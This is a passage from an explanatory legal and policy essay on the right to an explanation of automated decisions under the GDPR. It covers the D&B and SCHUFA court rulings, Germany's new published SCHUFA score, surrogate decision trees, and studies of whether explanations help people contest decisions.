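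CK's right to check her own data comes from another part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data themselves. Marta could therefore ask Aldport for her file and find the hostel stay that the city had recorded as a tenancy, whether or not the explanation mentioned it. Under Regulation B, refused borrowers in the United States get only a notice of the principal reasons.

In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) object to the court's ruling because they think it denies access to the formula. Most customers cannot follow a complex formula, they argue, but an expert working for them could condense it into something they understand, audit it or use it in a lawsuit. They also point out that the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had read the GDPR as requiring a description of the method, the criteria and their weighting.

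The ruling may be less restrictive than some accounts suggest. The court said that a formula alone does not satisfy the duty to explain, so an operator can still supply one along with a plain explanation. A claimant who demanded the formula would find it harder to get, because the court also quoted official guidelines under which operators do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must get enough information to check that the explanation is true. The Court of Justice answered that she is entitled to an explanation of what D&B actually did, but did not say that she must be able to verify it. It treated verification mainly as a matter for authorities and courts when it ruled on trade secrets.

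### When the operator claims a trade secret

An operator that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part.

Whether protecting a business secret justifies limiting access must be decided case by case. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise such a secret. Under the GDPR's preamble, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not result in withholding all information.

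Under the GDPR, an operator can keep using its system and keep some of its secrets, provided that someone independent has looked at them. This is a compromise between the positions of a French and an American court. France's constitutional court does not let an administration rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it has to keep secret. The American judge in the Houston teachers' case let the software company keep its secrets but said the school district might have to stop using the scores.

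The procedure depends heavily on that independent body. An authority may lack the skill or the time to test a model, or may accept the operator's view of what people need to know. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a German court disagreed with a June 2020 decision by the data protection commissioner in the German state of Hesse, who had found SCHUFA's standard disclosures sufficient and accepted that SCHUFA would lose a competitive advantage if it revealed the weights.

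### What this implies for a surrogate rule

The D&B judgment does not mention surrogate rules, so their legal position has to be inferred from paragraphs 58 to 66. Suppose Aldport keeps its model and answers every request with the four-line tree, which matches the model for 95% of the 3,000 households. The tree is concise and easy to understand, so the city meets the requirements on form. It has probably explained what it "actually applied" for some households but not for others.

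The tree gives the wrong result for 150 households. A family that reads "offer" on the leaflet and "wait" in its letter is in much the same position as CK, who received a good score from D&B and a refusal from the phone company. In paragraph 65, the court required D&B to explain how its actual profiling had produced its result. By the same reasoning, Aldport would owe each of these families an explanation of the model's decision. It would be no defence that the tree is right for 95% of households, because each person has a right to an explanation of the result in her own case.

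The tree can also give the right result for the wrong reason. If it cites a court order but the model relied on rent arrears, the explanation would mislead the family about which of its data the city used, which conflicts with paragraph 61.

In many other cases, the tree may name facts that did matter to the model and leave out dozens that mattered slightly. This seems acceptable under paragraphs 59 and 60, which call for simple ways of conveying the rationale or the criteria, because no simple account of a model with 200 inputs can be complete. If "actually applied" ruled out every simplification, an operator could comply only by disclosing the whole procedure, which the court said would not be a proper explanation either.

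The nine paragraphs are best read together as allowing an explanation to leave things out but requiring what it states to be true of the deployed policy. A defender of surrogates could cite paragraph 62, where the court thought a counterfactual might be enough even though it doesn't describe how a model works inside, as a sign that the court perhaps wanted only a useful account. But a counterfactual is still a claim about the system that made the decision, and the operator can test it on that system.

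The city could apply this test to Marta's letter. Her file wrongly shows four months of homelessness, and the tree implies that she would get an offer at six. The city can check this by running the model on her file with six months instead of four. If her estimated risk rises to 43%, the statement is true and can go in the letter. If it rises only to 36%, she would still have to wait, and the city would have to leave the statement out, however accurately the tree predicts the model's decisions for other households.

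Aldport could still publish the tree as general guidance, as long as it said the tree is sometimes wrong and sent each household an explanation checked against the model. A replacement rule would be simpler. The city could send Marta the rule, the line it applied and the facts it used, and all of this would be true. The court's objection to complex formulas does not apply to four lines of plain text. But Article 22 depends on whether a decision is automated, not on how complex it is, so if a computer applied the four lines without real human involvement, Marta would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

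### The SCHUFA rulings of October 2026

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), dealt with the same duty on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written judgments. SCHUFA compares each person with statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. It sorts the data into types, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year and length of credit history.

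In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the data it stored about them and the scores it had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data. The letters were much more informative than D&B's remark about equal weighting, but the parties still disagreed about how much each type of data affected the scores.

The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to explain its scores in more detail. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned these judgments because the duty to explain applies only when a score was decisive for a decision with significant consequences, such as a company's refusal to sign a contract. The Dresden court must now rehear the cases and check whether each score meets this condition.

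SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the reasons for the judgments also help consumers. A refused customer has to prove that the score was decisive, which is hard without seeing the bank's internal records. The BGH therefore lets her rely on a presumption that the score was the reason if, for example, SCHUFA sends it to the bank on Monday and the bank refuses her loan on Tuesday. The BGH named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

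The judgments also reject SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm. In 2014, under an older data protection law, the BGH had treated the formula, the weights and the make-up of the comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the customer's interest in transparency (summarised in a conference talk by Blasek, 2025). The law firm Hunton explained at the time that customers could find out which matters a bureau considered, but not how it weighed them.

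Under the 2026 judgments, if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The 2023 letters would not be enough. The judgments seem to require more than the single counterfactual that the Court of Justice thought might be enough. A customer who learns that she would have qualified with one fewer credit card still doesn't know how much her card applications counted compared with an old unpaid bill.

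The BGH left it to the court in Dresden to decide how detailed the explanation must be. The claimants also have to reword two of their requests, which the BGH found too vague. The BGH also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score" at all, since SCHUFA calculates that score only for consumers themselves. Someone who shows her base score to a landlord and then loses the flat might find that nobody has to explain the score.

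Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the rest of the ruling, because people can inspect the scoring system only after it has harmed them. In her view, this turns a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage. Her criticism is strongest when the rule itself is flawed. Anyone in Aldport who read the four-line tree could see that eviction lowers a family's priority, and could ask the council to change the rule before any family lost its place. Under the BGH's approach, people would learn how a secret system scores them only after being refused.

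The wording of the GDPR gives Hubrig some support. Article 15(1)(h) grants the information "at least" in cases of automated decision-making under Article 22, so the duty could extend to other cases. Articles 13 and 14 also require operators to provide the same kind of information without a request, including when they collect data from the person. However, under a wider duty, a bureau that calculates millions of scores could face many requests about scores that affected nobody.

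The four cases concern letters about SCHUFA's old scoring method. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing that method with a new score based on twelve published criteria. Hubrig argues that the rulings still matter because they interpret the GDPR, which applies to any score.

### Whether explanation methods can meet these duties

The BGH's requirement is fairly clear if a score is a weighted sum. In a random forest or a neural network, a payment default has no single weight. The operator would have to estimate its contribution, and Bordt and colleagues showed that the common methods for doing so can disagree. The Court of Justice's wording implies that there is a procedure someone can state in plain language. An operator that chooses a model without such a procedure risks having no explanation that will satisfy a court.

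Counterfactuals avoid part of this problem, but the operator still chooses which ones to give. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a bureau could pick examples that make its decisions look good, since a franker explanation might expose it to a lawsuit. They propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that could inspect the model, produce standardised explanations and send them to people on request. This would let the bureau keep its secrets without giving it control over the explanation.

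An intermediary that checked only the bureau's own explanations might not be enough, because Hinns and colleagues found that auditors can fail to recognise a hand-picked counterfactual.

Huang and Grote object that counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong entries. This matters less under the GDPR, because people have a separate right of access to their data. The judgment doesn't require the "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose, but such access would suit paragraph 62 of the judgment well, because Marta could ask about the changes that interest her instead of accepting the one that the city selected.

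### Credit, scoring and high-risk AI

The GDPR right has a gap when a person takes a real part in the decision. If a loan officer weighs the score with other evidence and decides for herself, Article 22 may not apply, and the operator may then have no duty to explain the score. Two newer EU laws partly fill this gap.

| Provision | Who must explain | Which decisions | What the explanation covers |
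|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The operator, or a bureau whose score is decisive | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

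The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers any credit check that involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision, so the borrower does not have to show that the score was decisive. She can also give the lender her view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. This lets her take the explanation to someone who can change the result, which a credit bureau usually cannot do. But the directive covers only consumer credit, so it would probably not have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract, and it would not help Marta.

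Germany was late in passing the law that implements the directive. The law took effect on 20 November 2026. The Hamburg financial research institute iff (2026) considers the extension to loans under €200 the most important change, and expects that the new rules can help protect people from taking on too much debt.

The Bundestag replaced section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which covered scoring, with a new section 37a in the same act. The government wanted a clear legal basis for scoring after the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, since Article 22 allows a national law to authorise automated decisions if it protects the people affected. A 2024 draft of the section would have required scorers to disclose, on request, the criteria that influenced a score most and how they were weighted.

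The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim but objected in February to a draft that banned the use of address data without exception. Such a ban helps people contest a score in a way that an explanation alone does not, because a customer would only have to show that the bureau had used her address, not how much it had counted. But national law cannot take away rights that the GDPR grants. The Court of Justice held that a member state may not settle the balance between access and secrecy in advance, so section 37a could not restore the blanket protection that SCHUFA had after 2014.

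Article 86 of the AI Act covers, among others, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits and services, so it could well apply to Aldport's model. It applies even when an official makes the final decision. Marta could ask the city for a clear and meaningful explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. "Main elements" suggests that a summary is enough, but it must reflect the decision the city actually took, so a surrogate that cited the wrong facts would probably fail here too. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

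The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Article 86 to start applying. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the definition of a high-risk system, on which Article 86 relies. An operator could therefore argue that, under the proposal as drafted, nobody can use the right in Article 86 until the definition applies.

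The Omnibus proposal would also amend the GDPR to make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract, and therefore lawful to automate, even if a human could have made it. It would also let operators refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might use this against a refused borrower who asked about her score in order to challenge the refusal. She could answer that, according to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of the right is to help people contest automated decisions.

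## Whether people can use a published rule: Germany's new credit score and user studies

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a credit score that people can calculate for themselves, unlike the scores at issue in the October 2026 rulings on the company. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all of Germany's adults, so the new score is a large practical test of what people do with a published rule.

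### Twelve criteria that add up

The new score runs from 100 to 999, according to SCHUFA, and a higher score means better creditworthiness. A person's score is the sum of the points they earn on twelve criteria. The lawyer Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the old scores drew on about 250 items of data. According to Expatica, the criteria that remain include payment defaults, the age of the oldest bank account and credit card, time at the current address, recent enquiries, and loans still running.

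SCHUFA publishes the points for each criterion. These are the points for payment defaults and for the age of the oldest credit card:

| Criterion | Situation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None on file | 264 |
| | Settled two years ago or more | 152 |
| | Settled one year ago | 135 |
| | Just settled | 100 |
| | Still unpaid | No score |
| Oldest credit card | 15 years or more | 81 |
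| | 10 years | 74 |
| | 5 years | 59 |
| | 1 year | 23 |
| | 6 months | 14 |
| | Less than 6 months | 0 |
| | No credit card | 24 |

Suppose Jonas has just paid an old phone bill that the phone company had reported as a default. He has no credit card, and he earns 430 points on the other ten criteria. His score is 100 + 24 + 430, or 554. If nothing else changes, it rises to 589 after one year and 606 after two. SCHUFA deletes a settled default of this kind after three years, which raises his score to 718.

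Jonas can also work out how many points an error takes off his score. A company may report a default only if, among other conditions, the customer has not disputed the debt and has failed to pay after at least two written reminders. If Jonas had disputed the bill, the entry should not be on his file, and removing it would add 164 points at once. He could not calculate this from a list of reasons like those American lenders send.

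The table also shows him that taking out his first credit card would lower his score, which he might not expect. His score would be 24 points lower for the first six months, 10 points lower for the next six, and 1 point lower during the second year. SCHUFA reasons that a person without a card poses no credit risk from one, while a new cardholder has yet to show that they can handle it. Jonas may or may not find this convincing, but he can see the rule and argue with it.

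He still cannot tell whether a bank will lend to him, because the table has no pass mark. SCHUFA supplies the score, and the bank decides how to weigh his 718 points alongside other data. The published part of a German credit decision therefore covers only one input to the deployed policy. Aldport's points table, by contrast, guarantees an offer at six points.

### A new design and its unknown accuracy

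SCHUFA redesigned its score, and nothing in its account suggests that it distilled the new score from the old ones. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* described a planned single score, based on 10 to 15 factors, that SCHUFA wanted to be able to explain. The company also considered changes since it built the old scores in 2016, such as the growth of very small loans and comparison websites. The new score is therefore evidence about how people receive a short public rule, but not about how well distillation works.

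Even so, SCHUFA has published a figure that resembles fidelity. Huertas reports that 83% of people stay in the same score class, 9% move up, and 8% move down, most often from "excellent" to "good". If these shares hold for all 68 million people, about 11.6 million changed class, including about 5.4 million who moved down. The policy has changed for these people, as it would with a replacement rule.

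The figure does not show which score is better at predicting who will pay. SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this, but Huertas gives no numbers for the old scores or the new one. A useful comparison would apply both to the same past customers. Suppose 300 of 10,000 borrowers later defaulted, and a lender would have refused the 1,000 with the lowest scores. If the old score put 180 of the defaulters in that group and the new one put 165 there, a lender using the new score would have approved 15 more defaulters per 10,000 borrowers. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the industry can tell how much accuracy was lost by switching to a score that people can add up.

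Huertas advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria are enough for their purposes, because the new score may distinguish less finely between customers. Some lenders may respond by adding their own data or models. The public score would then matter less to the decision, and the additions would be as hard to understand as the old scores were.

### Reading one score and being judged by another

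Not all companies adopted the published rule. Corporate customers have been able to use the new score since April 2025. BIIA reports that SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, postponed the tool that explains the score to consumers until enough companies had switched. When the tool went live in March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's industry scores were using the new one.

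According to SCHUFA, those companies included 8 of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% of companies, and 25 of the top 100, to be using the new score by the end of 2026. Large customers presumably request far more scores than small ones, so the share of credit checks that use the new score could be well below the share of companies that use it. SCHUFA has given all customers until the end of 2028 to switch, and banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval first.

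In the meantime, a company may judge Jonas by a different score from the one he sees. If he sees 718 in the app but is refused by a phone company that still buys the old telecommunications score, the twelve criteria do not explain the refusal. They are then worse than a surrogate rule, because nobody fitted them to match the old score. European law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, so he would be entitled to an explanation of the old score if it was decisive. Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, adds that since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. But Jonas would first have to find out which score the phone company used.

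Part of this problem will remain after the transition. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which found that SCHUFA has sold a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Lenders request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also buy extra data on a person from a pool of 40 criteria. *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reports that the mortgage score uses different features and weights, and that SCHUFA plans more special models.

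SCHUFA denies breaking a promise. It says it never announced a single score for everything, and that the new score replaces only the six industry scores. However, heise online had described the plan as replacing well over 50 scores with one.

There is a good argument for a separate mortgage score. IT Finanzmagazin, which is otherwise scathing about SCHUFA's conduct, points out that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. But that doesn't justify keeping the mortgage rule secret when people can read the one for phone contracts, especially since a mortgage may be the largest loan of their lives. SCHUFA could publish a points table for mortgages too, and with 300 requests a week, the mortgage business is small enough for a trial.

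### What people disputed

German consumer advice centres heard from people whose scores had changed. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the centres' national federation, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), analyses case reports from March to May 2026. The centres write up cases they find especially noteworthy, so vzbv warns that the reports cannot show how common any problem is. People whose scores rose also had little reason to visit an advice centre. The reports still show what kinds of objection people raise once they can see a rule.

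Some objections concerned facts. One man wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. The company asked for an official certificate of residence, which he would have had to pay for, and did not tell him where it got its own date. The published rule let him see that the date affected his score, which should make such an error easy to fix, but it did not lower the cost of proving the right date.

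Many more of the objections in the analysis attacked the rule itself:

- People who switched bank, electricity supplier or phone company to save money objected to losing points for it.
- One man asked what his flat had to do with his finances, after learning that a house move can lower a score.
- Another objected that the credit card criterion seems to reward people for living on credit for as long as possible.
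- A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treats the normal circumstances of his age as signs of risk.

The points table supports the 22-year-old. Someone who gets a first credit card at 18 cannot earn the full 81 points before turning 33. At 22, the same person has had a card for four years at most and earns fewer than 59 points. Biallo reports SCHUFA's assurance that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria. That can be true even when several criteria depend heavily on age, much as the Swiss trees treated men and women differently without using sex as an input. Under the old scores, a young customer could have suspected that age affected the score but could not have calculated how much.

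Whether the criterion is unfair is a separate question. If people with old credit cards repay more reliably, a lender has a reason to consider a card's age, but a young customer can answer that he had no chance to earn those points. Settling the argument would require figures on how often 22-year-olds with low scores fail to pay, which the points table does not contain.

Another man had more than €300,000 in liquid savings and no debts, yet scored 695. Like Marta with her landlord's letter, he complains that the rule leaves out a fact that should count. vzbv asks lawmakers for a hardship procedure that would let people present such facts. A bank that sees his savings can take them into account, but a phone company that checks only the score will not.

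Some of the objections have partial answers. People feared that comparing offers would lower their scores, but according to Huertas, the new score counts all enquiries within 28 days as one. vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for people who switch providers. This is difficult partly because data protection law may require SCHUFA to stop using a contract once it has ended, so a customer who changes banks loses the record of their loyalty.

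SCHUFA's replies to individuals were less helpful. One man wrote in early April and had heard nothing by early May. Another asked specific questions and received a general explanation of the procedure. A third asked for a review because he disagreed with his score, and SCHUFA told him it was correct and could not be changed. He was disputing how SCHUFA assesses people, but whoever answered him could only check whether his points had been added up properly. If they had been, SCHUFA's answer may well have been right.

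SCHUFA is a private company whose customers are lenders. The reform's weak point as a means of contesting decisions is that people can object to a criterion, but there is no public hearing on the points and no court that routinely reviews them. The lung patients who fought a change in their allocation score had a committee, a comment period and a federal agency to write to. In Germany, organised pressure has to come from groups such as vzbv, which campaigns for consumers and chose its examples to support that work.

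vzbv reports that some people felt forced to base decisions about contracts and providers on their score. Planning this way may mean paying higher bank charges to keep an old account, though advocates of published rules count the ability to plan as a benefit. According to Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update*, the oldest bank contract is worth up to 69 points, so someone about to apply for a loan has a reason to keep it.

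Most people may never try to use the published rule. Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reports a survey from around the launch in which most Germans had never looked up their score and barely understood how SCHUFA calculates it. The free account could change that over time, but Huertas reports that SCHUFA updates the account's data and scores only at the start of each quarter. Someone checking for an error in late September may therefore see figures from the beginning of July.

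### Whether people can follow a distilled tree

Using a decision tree that an operator has distilled from a learned policy is harder than adding up twelve numbers, and few researchers have tested whether people can do it. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method that Li and colleagues had used to turn networks into formulas. They extracted a tree from a neural network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man, then gave it to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that had produced the network.

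Each participant saw four situations from the game along with the tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. Qian and Zhao recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They conclude that their approach substantially improves people's understanding of how the player behaves.

The task tests something narrower than that conclusion. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen. One path checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and ends at action 7. A participant can get this right by comparing numbers, without knowing what the features mean or why the player moves as it does. Qian and Zhao themselves list the meaningless features as a limitation.

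An answer also counted as correct if it matched the tree, whatever the original network would have done. The trees in the study vary widely in how often they agree with their networks. One, for the game Road Runner, agreed in only 54.7% of states, so a person who read it perfectly would still be wrong about the network almost half the time. For the same reason, a high trust rating would not show that the trust was deserved.

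For yes-or-no decisions, the two sources of error are easy to combine. Suppose families in Aldport read the four-line tree correctly 95% of the time. If the tree is the replacement rule, they predict the city's decision correctly 95% of the time. If it is a surrogate with 90% fidelity, they are right when both they and the tree are right, and also when both are wrong, since two errors cancel. That makes

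0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

So 14% of families would expect the wrong decision, instead of 5%.

The participants were also very different from the people who most need such rules. They knew the technology and had nothing at stake, whereas some of the people in the Idaho case could not read their own budget notices. A test with housing applicants, using facts they recognise and a form like the one they would receive, would provide much better evidence of whether a distilled tree is useful to them. The players in the money-sharing game were more like ordinary people and preferred the simple formula, but nobody asked them to apply it.

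### Whether fewer appeals is a success

An operator may hope that explaining its decisions will reduce disputes. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) describes a test of this by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

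| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Both kinds of explanation made people more trusting and less inclined to appeal. But on average, even people who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing (the midpoint of the scale is 4). The ruling was also hypothetical, so participants had no money or liberty at stake and no lawyer to pay.

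The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. This feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between the two. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, sees this as a reason for courts to explain how they use AI, because doing so shows people that the court takes their concerns seriously.

The same finding is a reason for caution. If people respond mostly to the courtesy of being given an explanation, a false explanation might calm them as well as a true one. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a person with one decision and one explanation cannot tell the two apart. Participants' intention to appeal was almost the same after an account of how the AI reached its recommendation as after a general description of the system, which also suggests that the content of the explanation mattered little to them. The account should be far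 more useful for finding a mistake, but because the case was imagined, participants may have had little to check it against.

Whether a fall in appeals is good depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 900 of them sound and 100 wrong.

| | Appeals against sound rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 600 |
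| Explanation reassures everybody equally | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Explanation helps people spot errors | 370 | 80 | 450 |

Appeals fall by a quarter in both of the last two rows. In the second row, 15 fewer people challenge a wrong ruling. In the third, 20 more people challenge a wrong ruling, and far fewer spend money and months on a hopeless case. The Dublin figures do not separate sound rulings from wrong ones, so they cannot distinguish between these outcomes. In a follow-up, researchers could plant a mistake in half the cases, such as a date that the participant knows to be false, and see whether an explanation that mentions the date makes people more likely to appeal.

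Several of the complaints about SCHUFA identify real features of the rule that SCHUFA has to defend or change. An operator that measured success by the absence of disputes would still regard the complaints as a failure of the reform. A published rule should discourage people from disputing a correct sum and encourage them to dispute a bad criterion, so the number of complaints could rise or fall.

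Operators that already hear appeals can tell which row applies to them by also counting how many succeed. If reviewers catch every error, 10% of appeals succeed in each of the first two rows and about 18% in the third. If a benefits office starts sending explanations and appeals fall but their success rate stays the same, the office has probably persuaded some people to accept its mistakes.
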